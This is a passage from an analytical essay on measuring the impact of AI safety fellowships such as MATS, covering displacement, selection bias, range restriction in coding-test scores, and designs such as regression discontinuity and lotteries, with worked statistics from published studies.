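Credentials have some value because they save employers time. Hiring takes up staff time, which matters most when the people best able to judge an applicant are busy senior researchers. If an employer would have hired the same fellow after another month of searching, the programme has saved the employer that month without adding a researcher.

MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees put the most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. A fellowship can provide both, because a mentor works with a fellow for months. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

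Other interviewees thought fellowships were too short to judge people well, because three months is often not enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Employers also wanted mentors to write standardised assessments of their fellows, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. At present, a place on a fellowship seems to help employers more with drawing up a shortlist than with making the final choice.

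The time saved also has to exceed the time mentors spend. In winter 2023–24, mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with each MATS fellow, or about 30 hours over ten weeks. Those hours also produce research and training, so they shouldn't all be counted as time spent on selection. But if screening were a fellowship's main benefit, a shorter trial might provide it with less of mentors' time. Organisers could ask hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person, and whom they would have hired if the fellow hadn't applied.

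Displacement should be a smaller problem when alumni start organisations, because they create jobs instead of taking existing ones. One alumnus, whom Kidd identifies as Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. Founders may still compete with other organisations for grants and staff. If a founder's grant would otherwise have funded an equally good organisation, the founder has displaced that organisation rather than another job applicant.

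AI Safety Camp also lists two founders of Apollo and four other people who worked there among its alumni. Both programmes could be right to claim some credit. Perhaps the founders would not have become interested in the field without the camp, and would not have met the right people without MATS. Apollo would then not exist without both programmes, so each could claim one new organisation as its effect. A funder can use each claim to judge what would be lost by closing that programme, but can't add the claims together, as with placement rates.

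Projects that nobody else was planning are also less likely to displace anything. In the discussion of *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)*, one of the camp's organisers said the camp aimed to start worthwhile projects and collaborations that would otherwise not have happened. It lets people propose their own projects and helps them recruit a team, so there is often no vacancy that another applicant could have filled. But a new project can still be unimportant, and Habryka's doubts about the camp were mostly about the quality of its projects.

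### How much displacement to expect

Displacement depends mainly on what limits the number of researchers in the field. If employers have money and supervisors but can't find suitable people, training one more person lets them fill an empty post. If plenty of suitable people are competing for a fixed number of posts, training another mostly changes who gets hired.

The interviews by MATS Research suggest that junior technical research is closer to the second case. Many talented newcomers are entering the field, but there are too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior person can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but internal limits on headcount held them back. AI Safety Camp likewise told donors in early 2025 that the bottlenecks had moved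 to management and funding for salaries.

The supply of newcomers is large. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the evidence on talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build up the field itself.

The 23 interviews are not a representative survey. MATS chose the organisations, spoke to relatively few people working on governance, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It also has a stake in the conclusions, and its report ends with an appeal for donations, which is a reason for caution about its claim that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Its finding that employers can't absorb all the promising juniors is more credible, because it is awkward for an organisation that trains them.

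Employers' high standards could also mean that fellows displace fewer people than the number of applicants suggests. An organisation that can't risk a bad hire may leave a post empty when nobody meets its standard. If only one applicant in a hundred meets it, and a fellowship produced that applicant, there may have been nobody else suitable to hire. But if a team can supervise only three juniors, a better applicant may improve the team without increasing the number of juniors.

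On this evidence, we should expect a lot of displacement when a fellow takes an ordinary junior research post, and less when the fellow can supervise others or has a rare combination of skills. In governance, for example, interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, so someone with experience of both may be hard to replace. Displacement in junior technical work may also increase. Organisations expected to need fewer people for it within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of the routine work and experienced engineers are better at spotting the systems' mistakes.

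A fellow can start by displacing another junior researcher and later help relieve the shortage of supervisors. If she becomes a senior researcher who supervises three people, the field can employ more newcomers. But that takes years, and the programme can claim credit only if the person she displaced would not have become an equally good supervisor.

Employers already have much of the information needed to check these guesses, including how long their vacancies stay open, how often they readvertise a job and how many suitable people apply. If most junior posts attract several applicants whom the employer would gladly have hired, b is high, and placement rates greatly overstate how many people fellowships add to the field. The rates are more accurate if b is low, which would be the case if searches regularly fail because nobody suitable applies.

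## How selection distorts the results

Fellows can't reliably say what they would have done without a programme, so evaluators may prefer to look at what other people did. But the people a selective fellowship admits would probably have done better than the others even if it had never run. Writing Y1 and Y0 as before for outcomes with and without the programme, we can split the gap between fellows and other people into two parts:

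fellows' average Y1 − others' average Y0

= (fellows' average Y1 − fellows' average Y0) + (fellows' average Y0 − others' average Y0)

The first bracket contains the programme effect on fellows, and the second contains selection bias, the gap that would have existed anyway.

Suppose that 60% of fellows work in AI safety a year after a programme, that 45% of fellows would have done so without it, and that 20% of rejected applicants do. The gap between fellows and rejected applicants is 40 percentage points, but the programme caused only 15 of them. The other 25 arise because the programme chose people who were already more likely to enter the field. Collecting more data doesn't help, because an evaluator with ten thousand people in each group would still find a gap of 40 points.

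Selection bias can also make an effect look smaller than it is. A course for newcomers might turn away applicants who already know the field well. If 30% of those applicants find work in AI safety, and the course raises its fellows' share from 20% to 35%, comparing the two groups would show a difference of only 5 percentage points, even though the course's effect is 15.

Candidates, as well as organisers, influence who attends. They decide whether to apply and, if offered a place, whether to accept, which depends on their other offers and sometimes on whether they can afford to attend unpaid. All these decisions affect the participants' average Y0.

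The same problem affects comparisons between two formats of one programme. If a 12-week cohort does better than an earlier 8-week one, the gap is the effect of the extra weeks plus any gap there would have been if both cohorts had stayed for 8. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, part of the May 2026 analysis of MATS's records, reports 878 applicants for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026. With two and a half times as many applicants, MATS could have selected a stronger cohort whatever else it changed.

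### Applying at a turning point

Comparing fellows with their own earlier selves seems to avoid the problem, since the same people are in both groups. But people change without a programme too:

rise among fellows = programme effect + rise that would have happened anyway

Selection bias is probably large in AI safety because many people have already decided to change career when they apply. This was one weakness of Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp. A before-and-after count such as BlueDot's attributes the whole change to the programme, even when participants had decided on it before applying.

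Research on job training shows how large the resulting errors can be. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, studied an American programme of the 1970s that gave people with very poor job prospects 9 to 18 months of supported work. Administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group that received nothing. The two groups were alike at the start, so the difference in their later earnings was a fair estimate of the programme's effect. LaLonde then set the control group aside and tried to reproduce this estimate with the methods economists used when they had no randomised trial.

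| Method | Estimated effect on men's annual earnings | Estimated effect on women's annual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | $886 | $851 |
| Trainees' own rise in earnings since 1975 | $2,910 | $3,775 |
| Comparison with household heads in a national survey | −$15,578 | −$3,357 |
| Same comparison, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$2,143 |
| Adjusted comparison with only the survey members most like the trainees | −$509 | $2,915 |

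The before-and-after estimates are three to four times too high. Trainees had joined when their earnings were low. The men had earned $2,860 two years before the programme but only $1,472 in the year before it, so some recovery was likely in any case. Men in the control group, who got no help from the programme, earned $2,063 more in 1978 than in 1975.

The national comparisons err in the opposite direction because the survey members were much better off to begin with. Adjusting for age, schooling and race removed about half of the earnings gap for men, but the result still implied that the programme had cut their earnings by $8,000 a year. LaLonde also tried models that estimated who would join the programme as well as what they would earn. These came somewhat closer, but their estimates for men ranged from a loss of $1,333 to a gain of $213.

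The last figure for women is the most worrying. The comparison group was women who had received welfare in 1975 and were out of work in 1976. They had earned $937 in 1975, compared with $895 for the trainees, and had similar schooling. An evaluator would have had no reason to suspect a problem from these figures, yet the estimate was about three and a half times the true effect. One possible explanation is that the trainees had all applied for a work programme and the women in the comparison group had not. Evaluators of AI safety fellowships also have difficulty accounting for differences in motivation, because CVs are a poor record of it.

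Economists have since taken more care to compare similar people. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba used a subset of LaLonde's men with an extra year of earnings data, dropped survey members who did not resemble the trainees, and came close to the trial's result for that subset. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, conclude that such methods can sometimes reproduce a trial's result. When they reanalysed the data using only similar people, several modern methods gave similar answers. But most of these comparisons also found an "effect" on earnings from before the training, which the training could not have caused, so the groups must still have differed in some unmeasured way.

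Fellowships could use a placebo test, checking whether fellows had already published more than the comparison group before they applied. If they had, a gap in publications afterwards is weak evidence that the programme worked.

### A test that seems not to work

Selection also distorts comparisons among fellows. MATS gave applicants to several cohorts a timed coding test, and *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with MATS's admission decisions and mentors' later ratings.

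| Cohort | Applicants with a coding score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 (12%) | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 (8%) | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 (13%) | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A score with no connection to admission has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

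The coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. *MATS fellow selection* calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. The recommendation doesn't follow, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. Most applicants with poor coding scores never became fellows, and those who did must have impressed MATS in some other way.

Suppose performance depends equally on coding ability and on an applicant's other strengths, along with some luck. Among applicants, coding ability is unrelated to other strengths, and its correlation with performance is 0.50. The programme adds coding ability and other strengths together and admits the top 8%. An applicant with average coding ability needs other strengths about two standard deviations above average to get in, while an applicant whose coding ability is one standard deviation above average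 needs other strengths only about one standard deviation above average.

Fellows therefore have similar totals, although they reach them in different ways. Let v be the variance of the total among fellows divided by its variance among applicants. If we scale coding and performance so that each has a variance of 1 among applicants, then among fellows

variance of coding = variance of performance = (1 + v) / 2

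covariance of coding and performance = v / 2

correlation = v / (1 + v)

With no selection, v is 1 and the correlation is 0.50. For a normal distribution cut at the top 8%, v is about 0.16 and the correlation falls to about 0.14, an effect statisticians call range restriction. With 70 fellows, an evaluator can't statistically distinguish a correlation below about 0.23 from zero, and would need around 400 fellows for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14.

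Coding and other strengths were unrelated among applicants but have a correlation of −0.73 among fellows. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, found a similar effect when they simulated medical school admissions. They admitted 20% of 1,000 simulated applicants based on the sum of a test score and a school grade. Selection changed the correlation between the two from about zero to −0.71 and reduced the correlation between the test and later success from 0.57 to 0.37. They note that the psychologist Cyril Burt had called judging a test by its results within the selected group a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century earlier.

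This trade-off could also explain why MATS fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment. In cohort 8.0, coding scores had a correlation of −0.33 with both mission alignment and AI safety knowledge. Good programmers may really know and care less about AI safety, but the pattern would also appear if strong programmers could get in with less knowledge of the field than weaker ones needed.

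### How well the example fits MATS

The example exaggerates how much MATS relied on coding. If coding had counted for half of the admission decision, the AUC would have been about 0.88. The three cohorts contain 198 fellows in total, and their average correlation is about −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.05). That interval excludes 0.14, so the coding test probably predicted less well than the one in the example.

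A more realistic calculation starts from the AUC of 0.70 in cohort 8.0. If MATS admitted people on some overall impression, this AUC implies that coding scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with that impression. If the impression had a correlation of 0.6 with performance, and coding scores predicted performance only through their correlation with the impression, the correlation between coding scores and performance would be 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 among applicants and about 0.04 among fellows. The combined data are only just compatible with this. They are evidence against the coding test being a very good predictor, but they don't rule out a modest one, which can still be useful when 2,200 people apply for 120 places.

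The AUC may also overstate how well coding skill predicts admission. The analysis counts applicants who cheated on the test as having scored zero. If MATS rejected most of them, part of the apparent link between coding skill and admission comes from applicants being rejected for cheating.

Elsewhere the same analysis recognises the problem of range restriction. In summer 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly set some MATS applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, and 87 completed it. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that MATS's own combined application score correlated at only 0.05 with the results. The author warns that this group had already passed several rounds of selection and that the correlation in the whole pool would probably be higher. Coding scores, which came from a different version of the test, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.15, with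 an interval from −0.08 to 0.36. *MATS fellow selection* cites this result as further evidence against the coding test without repeating the warning about selection.

A better argument for dropping the test is that MATS may already have the same information from other parts of the application. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* looks at 676 applicants who reached the last stage of selection for summer 2026. Adding the coding score to the combined score raised the AUC for predicting whether any mentor wanted the applicant from 0.677 to 0.688, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this doesn't settle the disputed question of how well the applicants would have performed, because the AUC here measures only how well the scores predict mentors' choices.

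### What would settle it

The cleanest solution would be to admit a random sample of applicants and see how they did. *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests* makes this point about universities and adds that a selective university is unlikely ever to replace its admissions procedure with a lottery. Research on learner drivers came closer to this ideal. Zimmermann and colleagues describe how the researchers let people who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway, so they could see how both those who had passed and those who had failed drove.

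MATS could learn a lot without a lottery. It could keep giving the coding test but hide the scores from everyone until mentors had rated the fellows. Fellows' coding ability would then vary more, because nobody would have selected them for it directly and weak programmers would not have needed other strengths to make up for low scores. If the correlation between scores and ratings is about 0.21, MATS would need around 175 fellows for a good chance of detecting it, which is two cohorts at their current size if mentors rate most of them. MATS could not measure this correlation if it dropped the test.

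Statistical corrections are easier to carry out but depend more on assumptions. They use the scores of all applicants to estimate what the correlation would have been without selection. In simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues, the simplest formula gave estimates that were too low, while three others were right on average. When only 10% of 1,000 applicants were admitted, those three were typically wrong by about 0.1. The corrections also work only if the evaluator knows what the selectors based their decisions on. In the cohorts with coding scores and ratings, MATS mentors chose their own fellows, partly on evidence that the central records may not contain.

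In summer 2026, MATS made an exception for 14 applicants whose combined scores were too low, letting them through to the last stage because of their coding scores. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked five of these applicants as people they might take, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through in the normal way. Some mentors saw something in the strong coders that the combined score did not reflect. The coders' ratings at the end of the programme would be better evidence, though only a handful can have received places.

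### How much an application can predict

*MATS fellow selection* also claims that application data explain at most about 25% of the variance in mentors' ratings, and that selection from applications is therefore "fundamentally noisy". The figures come from *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which uses a regression for each cohort to find the weighted combination of application data that best matches the ratings. The share of the variance this combination explains, R², was 0.08 in cohort 7.0, 0.34 in 8.0 and 0.26 in 9.0, so two of the three values are above the claimed 25% limit.

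But R² rises whenever an analyst adds a predictor, even a meaningless one, because the regression can always use it to fit some of the chance variation. For cohort 7.0 the predictors were the coding score, level of education, and counts of the skills in which an applicant seemed familiar, practised or expert, which makes five. For 8.0 and 9.0 there were also four scores from MATS's application reviewers, which makes nine. With n fellows and p predictors, the usual correction is

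adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | R² expected from meaningless predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

After the correction, all three figures are below 25%, and in cohort 7.0 the application data explain no more than chance would. The count of five predictors is least certain for that cohort, because MATS may not have had the skill counts for it. With only two predictors, the adjusted figure would be 0.04. The analysis summary also gives smaller samples for 7.0 and 8.0 (37 and 58 fellows), but using them would change the adjusted figures only slightly.

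The reviewers' four scores seem to be the most useful part of the application. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests them without the coding score or education. Their R² was 0.16 among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 0.18 among 59 in cohort 9.0, or 0.12 in both after correction. The skill counts, which an AI model extracted from applicants' CVs, explain only about 1% of the variance after correction. As the author points out, these counts are a crude version of the full scoring system that MATS used in summer 2026.

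Even the corrected figures don't show that applications are a poor basis for choosing fellows. In the example with the top 8%, coding and other strengths together explain 50% of the variance in performance among applicants but only 14% among fellows, even though the programme chose exactly the right people. Mentors' ratings also measure fellows imperfectly. If only 25% of the variance in a rating reflected the fellow, as in the research on managers, no application could explain more than that, and 23% would be an excellent result.

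The author's narrower conclusion is more convincing. Applications may identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. A programme can be good at picking 120 people out of 2,200 and still have little idea which of the 120 will do best. Similarly, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that none of the admissions measures predicted students' performance in programmes that combine a medical degree with a doctorate.

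### Interview scores at Yale and the LSE

Two student groups have used the same kind of evidence to decide how selective to make their introductory discussion fellowships. Both groups belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

At Yale, organisers noticed that some people who had only just got in later became very active in the group. They looked back at four rounds between spring 2019 and summer 2020, in which they had interviewed 22 to 40 people and admitted the 15 or so with the highest scores. They ranked each round's fellows by later engagement, from becoming the group's president down to dropping out, and found correlations with interview scores of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers decided to stop using the scores for the time being and accept everyone above a basic standard. They also tentatively advised other groups with enough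 capacity to be less selective.

Readers objected that the study covered only the people who had scored well. One gave the example of basketball, where height has little to do with pay among professional players, but teams are still right to choose tall people. The organisers replied that in the two spring rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed.

This is a reasonable defence. If the interview score had a correlation of 0.50 with engagement among everyone interviewed, admitting the top 15 of 22 would reduce it only to about 0.37, and admitting the top 15 of 40 to about 0.30. The small samples were a bigger problem. With 15 fellows, even a correlation of 0.5 is barely distinguishable from zero, and the organisers' confidence interval for autumn 2019 ran from −0.37 to 0.69. But the four rounds together give an average correlation of about −0.05, with an interval of roughly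 −0.3 to 0.25, which is some evidence against a strong relationship, at least among people keen enough to apply, do some reading and turn up for an interview.

The organisers' measure of engagement would also have given a low rank to a fellow who left to do valuable work elsewhere. They knew of only about three rejected applicants who had later become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Readers suggested tracking every applicant, but the fellowship itself probably made people more engaged, so fellows would have ranked above rejected applicants even if the interviews had no predictive value. In a later round Yale admitted everyone it interviewed, which removes both the missing data on rejected interviewees and the need to compare fellows with people who never did the fellowship.

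The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) rejected about 60% of applicants and reported more encouraging results. It interviewed applicants in groups of four to six, who discussed an article, estimated the number of piano tuners in London and debated a difficult trade-off. Total application scores explained about 35% of the variance in fellows' overall performance, which combined engagement with the quality of their contributions to discussions. When the organisers used a regression to set the weights for the interview and five written criteria, the figure rose to 69%.

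These results rest on very few people. The relationship that explained 35% of the variance was significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, which by the usual test implies a sample of about 9 to 11 fellows. With ten fellows, six meaningless predictors would explain about 67% of the variance on average by chance, so the 69% is no evidence that the new weights are better. The interview result is more plausible, since an applicant who discusses things well in an interview will probably do so in a discussion group. But facilitators scored both, and they may have rated some fellows highly in the group because those fellows had already impressed them in the interview.

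Unlike Yale, the LSE group recorded engagement for rejected applicants as well as fellows. Total scores did not predict engagement at LSE either, and range restriction can't be the reason because no applicants were left out. However, the group measured engagement only during the fellowship term, which was too early to see who would stay involved.

The organisers also compared fellows with rejected applicants. Fellows were 35% more likely to engage with the group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the organisers controlled for application scores (p = 0.76). Selection bias could therefore explain the whole gap. But because admission depended on those same scores, few fellows and rejected applicants can have had similar ones, and a comparison between so few people could easily miss a real effect.

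## Comparing fellows with applicants who were turned away

Rejected applicants as a whole are a poor comparison group because of selection bias. But the last applicant a fellowship admits and the first one it rejects are often hard to tell apart. If applicants just above the cutoff go on to have different careers from those just below it, the fellowship may well be the reason.

### What programmes have published

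In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 of the field's talent programmes had published about their own impact. She found no comparison groups, whether from following up rejected applicants, matching fellows with outsiders or running a randomised trial. Two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave the full cost of each outcome. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began.

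Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the live page. The search could have missed documents, and the audit can't show what programmes know but haven't published. Its 17 entries also overlap, because Kairos and three programmes it runs each have one. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, replied that it would aim to include a comparison group with its next cohort. No AI safety programme appears to have published such a comparison since.

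Thomas-Walters considers it possibly the most significant finding in MATS's 2024 report that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects. She may be right, but people might also be willing to work unpaid because they expect the fellowship to give them something they can't get elsewhere. MATS would have to follow equally keen applicants it turned away to find out.

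### Evaluations that funders keep private

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never made them public. He expects it did the same for its other large grantees. If so, funders know more than the audit suggests, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of these investigations used a comparison group.

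Kidd also suggested that Coefficient Giving might do this better than an independent evaluator, because judging a programme's impact takes detailed knowledge of the research. He later said that a capable independent team would obviously be preferable, though hard to recruit. One critic pointed out that a grantmaker has a different job from an evaluator. It has to pick the best of the grants on offer, which it can do without measuring what would have happened otherwise.

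Thomas-Walters estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into AI safety talent programmes, and reports that Kairos raised $50 million based on a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. She noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to publish the fewest details. Kidd thinks AI Safety Camp commissioned its outside assessment because its fundraising had gone badly, while better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same.

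### Near misses

The simplest design compares fellows with near misses, the applicants who scored just below the cutoff. Eighteen months after making its decisions, a programme with 30 places could look up its 15 lowest-scoring fellows and the 15 highest-scoring applicants it rejected. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety as the main outcome and publications as a second one, because an evaluator can usually find both online. Whoever classifies the profiles should not know who was a fellow, so someone else would first have to remove any mention of the fellowship.

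Comparing only applicants who scored near the cutoff reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Suppose also that, even without the programme, an applicant's chance of working in the field rises by 1 percentage point with each extra point scored. Fellows who scored 70 to 80 average about 10 points more than applicants who scored 60 to 70. If the programme's true effect is 15 percentage points, the comparison will give an estimate of 25. Using a band of 5 points on each side reduces the estimate to 20, but leaves only about half as many people to compare.

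The bias is smaller if scores are a poor guide to how people will do. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023) summarizes one anonymous senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at a meeting before 2021 and rated how promising they seemed now. The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were about right on average. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people the researcher now rated highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

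One person's memory of single meetings is weak evidence about application scores, which usually rest on a CV, written answers and sometimes a test. The researcher also knew how the careers had turned out when guessing the first ratings, which probably made those ratings look more accurate than they were. Even so, if an experienced judge's impressions are often off by a point or more, the order of two applicants a fraction of a point apart is close to arbitrary. Thomas-Walters also concludes that scores are informative over a wide range but little better than chance near the cutoff.

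An evaluator without scores can compare how much two groups change. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) did this for EAGx, a series of conferences for people interested in effective altruism. They surveyed attendees and a comparison group before the conference and again six months later, and calculated

estimated effect = (change among attendees) − (change among the comparison group)

Fodor and Tidmarsh found no lasting change in attitudes or behaviour that they could attribute to the EAGx conference. Their method, difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start from different levels but assumes that they would have changed equally without the conference. That assumption would be risky for a fellowship, since many people apply just as they are about to change career. EAGx also selects its attendees, so Fodor and Tidmarsh could have compared attendees with narrowly rejected applicants, but did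 not.

### The jump at the cutoff

A regression discontinuity design estimates how outcomes vary with the score on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between the two lines. If S is an applicant's score, c the cutoff and Y the outcome,

effect at the cutoff = (average Y for S just above c) − (average Y for S just below c)

Few applicants have scores exactly there, so the evaluator uses everyone within a band and fits

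Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + dD(S − c)

where D is 1 for applicants at or above the cutoff and 0 for those below it. The slope below the cutoff is b, and d allows a different slope above it. The predicted outcome for someone who only just missed out is a, and τ is the jump, which is the estimated effect. In the example with scores out of 100, b would be 1 percentage point, and the method would recover the true effect of 15 points instead of 25.

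The estimate is valid if people just above and just below the cutoff would have had the same average outcome without the programme. If the cutoff is 70, reviewers can violate this assumption by raising a favourite's score from 69 to 70. An evaluator can look for signs of this by counting the applicants at each score, since unusually many at 70 and unusually few at 69 would be suspicious. People on both sides of the cutoff should also have had similar publication records before they applied.

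Someone who has rated hundreds of applications for programmes such as ML4Good's objected that a cutoff isn't always arbitrary. A programme with room for 25 people may admit only the 15 who meet its standard. The design still works in that case if reviewers score applicants first and the scores determine who gets in, but not if reviewers decide whom they want and then choose scores to match.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used such a cutoff to study grants for recent PhD graduates. The study covered every review score and funding decision from a €2 billion Dutch programme. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it. The researchers found no evidence that the winners did better because of work the first grant had paid for. Part of the gap arose because people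 who missed the first grant applied for others less often.

Fellowships could run into the same problem, because a comparison at the cutoff measures the difference between getting in and being rejected, and a rejection can change a career. Chan has spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another programme turned them down. If near misses leave the field for this reason, the comparison will overstate how much difference the fellowship's existence makes. Helping rejected applicants biases the comparison in the other direction. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, most of which direct people to something else they could do, and Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

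*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) used the design twice within one programme, Start-Up Chile. Judges scored the applicants, and roughly the top 100 in each round received about $40,000 and a place in a shared office. Some of these companies later competed for entrepreneurship training, which had a second cutoff. The researchers found no evidence that money and office space helped on their own, but companies that also received the training did significantly better. An accelerator is fairly similar to a fellowship in form, though a company's fundraising and growth are easier to measure than a contribution to AI safety.

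### Where MATS draws the line

MATS has the largest applicant pool for which detailed figures are public, but no single score decides who gets in. For summer 2026, an AI model scored the applications, and MATS passed the highest-scoring applicants to its mentors, who chose among them. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, part of the May 2026 analysis of the program's records, divides 1,683 applicants to MATS's empirical research track into fifths by score.

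| Applicants by score | Number | Reached the mentors | Ranked by at least one mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 30% | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 29% |

An applicant's chance of reaching the mentors rises with their score but does not jump from 0 to 100% at any score, partly because MATS also let people through by other routes. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 133 applicants who got through because MATS had recommended them for particular mentors during screening.

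Evaluators can still use a cutoff that only partly decides admission, in what statisticians call a fuzzy discontinuity design:

effect of the fellowship = (jump in outcomes at the cutoff) / (jump in the share admitted at the cutoff)

A small jump in admissions produces a very small jump in outcomes, which is hard to detect. According to *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked about 14% of the 235 lowest-scoring applicants who reached them. Even if MATS had admitted everyone in that 14% and nobody below the cutoff, a fellowship that raised the chance of placement by 15 percentage points would raise placement at the cutoff by only 0.14 × 15 = 2.1 points. To detect this, an evaluator would need about 50 times as many people as they would if the cutoff alone determined admission.

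The mentors' own ranked lists offer a better comparison. According to *MATS fellow selection*, MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. An evaluator could align the mentors' lists at the last person to receive an offer and compare the applicants just above and just below that point, all of whom a mentor had been willing to consider. But a mentor with two places will probably think hard about whom to rank second and whom third, because that decides who gets the last place. Those two applicants may therefore differ more than neighbors at the cutoff of a longer list would.

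Many rejected applicants also try again. In summer 2026, 567 of about 2,200 applicants had applied to MATS before, and *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that they made up 86 of the 188 people whom mentors ranked. Others join a different fellowship. If 40% of near misses do one of these, and any fellowship raises the chance of working in the field from 40% to 55%, then the near misses' placement rate will be

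(0.6 × 40%) + (0.4 × 55%) = 46%

and the gap between them and the fellows will be 9 points instead of 15. Dividing by the 60% difference in the share who did a fellowship gives 15 again, but only if the other fellowships work equally well. For an applicant deciding how much a rejection would cost her, the 9 points are the more useful figure, because she could try again too.

### Drawing lots

In a lottery, a programme first decides which applicants are good enough and then draws names. Everyone in the draw has the same chance, so any differences between winners and losers at that point are due to luck, including differences in traits that application forms don't record, such as motivation. The evaluator should compare everyone who won a place, including those who declined it, with everyone who lost. People who decline may have better offers, and leaving them out would reintroduce selection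 bias.

A programme can use a lottery for only some of its applicants. One suggestion for effective altruism conferences was to admit the obvious choices, reject the clearly unsuitable applicants and draw lots among the rest. The result then applies only to the people in the middle, who are also the ones a funder would pay for if the programme expanded a little.

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a randomised trial of summer programmes in science and engineering at an elite American technical institution. High-school students who won a place were more likely to graduate from an elite college and to take a degree in science or engineering than those who were turned away. An earlier study of one such programme compared students with similar records and also found benefits, but it could not fully rule out selection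 bias. In the trial, much of the effect seems to have come from students learning how college applications work and aiming higher, so a test of scientific knowledge at the end of the summer might have missed it. Because the participants were teenagers choosing colleges, the size of the effect is no guide to what a fellowship does for adults with research experience.

A lottery can also change who applies. After the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began allocating some small grants partly at random, about 500 more people a year applied. For a fellowship that already gets 2,200 applications, a similar increase could add a lot of reviewing work, though AI does much of the first scoring at MATS.

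### How many people each design needs

Even a perfect lottery can't detect a realistic effect in a single cohort. If p0 is the placement rate without the programme and p1 the rate with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 40% to 55%, this gives

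n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

or about 340 people in all.

A discontinuity design needs more applicants, because the evaluator has to separate the jump in outcomes at the cutoff from the trend in outcomes as scores rise. This is hard in a small sample because people with higher scores are also more likely to be fellows. If scores are spread evenly across the band around the cutoff, the design needs about four times as many applicants.

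| Rise in placement rate | Lottery, people per group | Discontinuity, people on each side |
|---|---|---|
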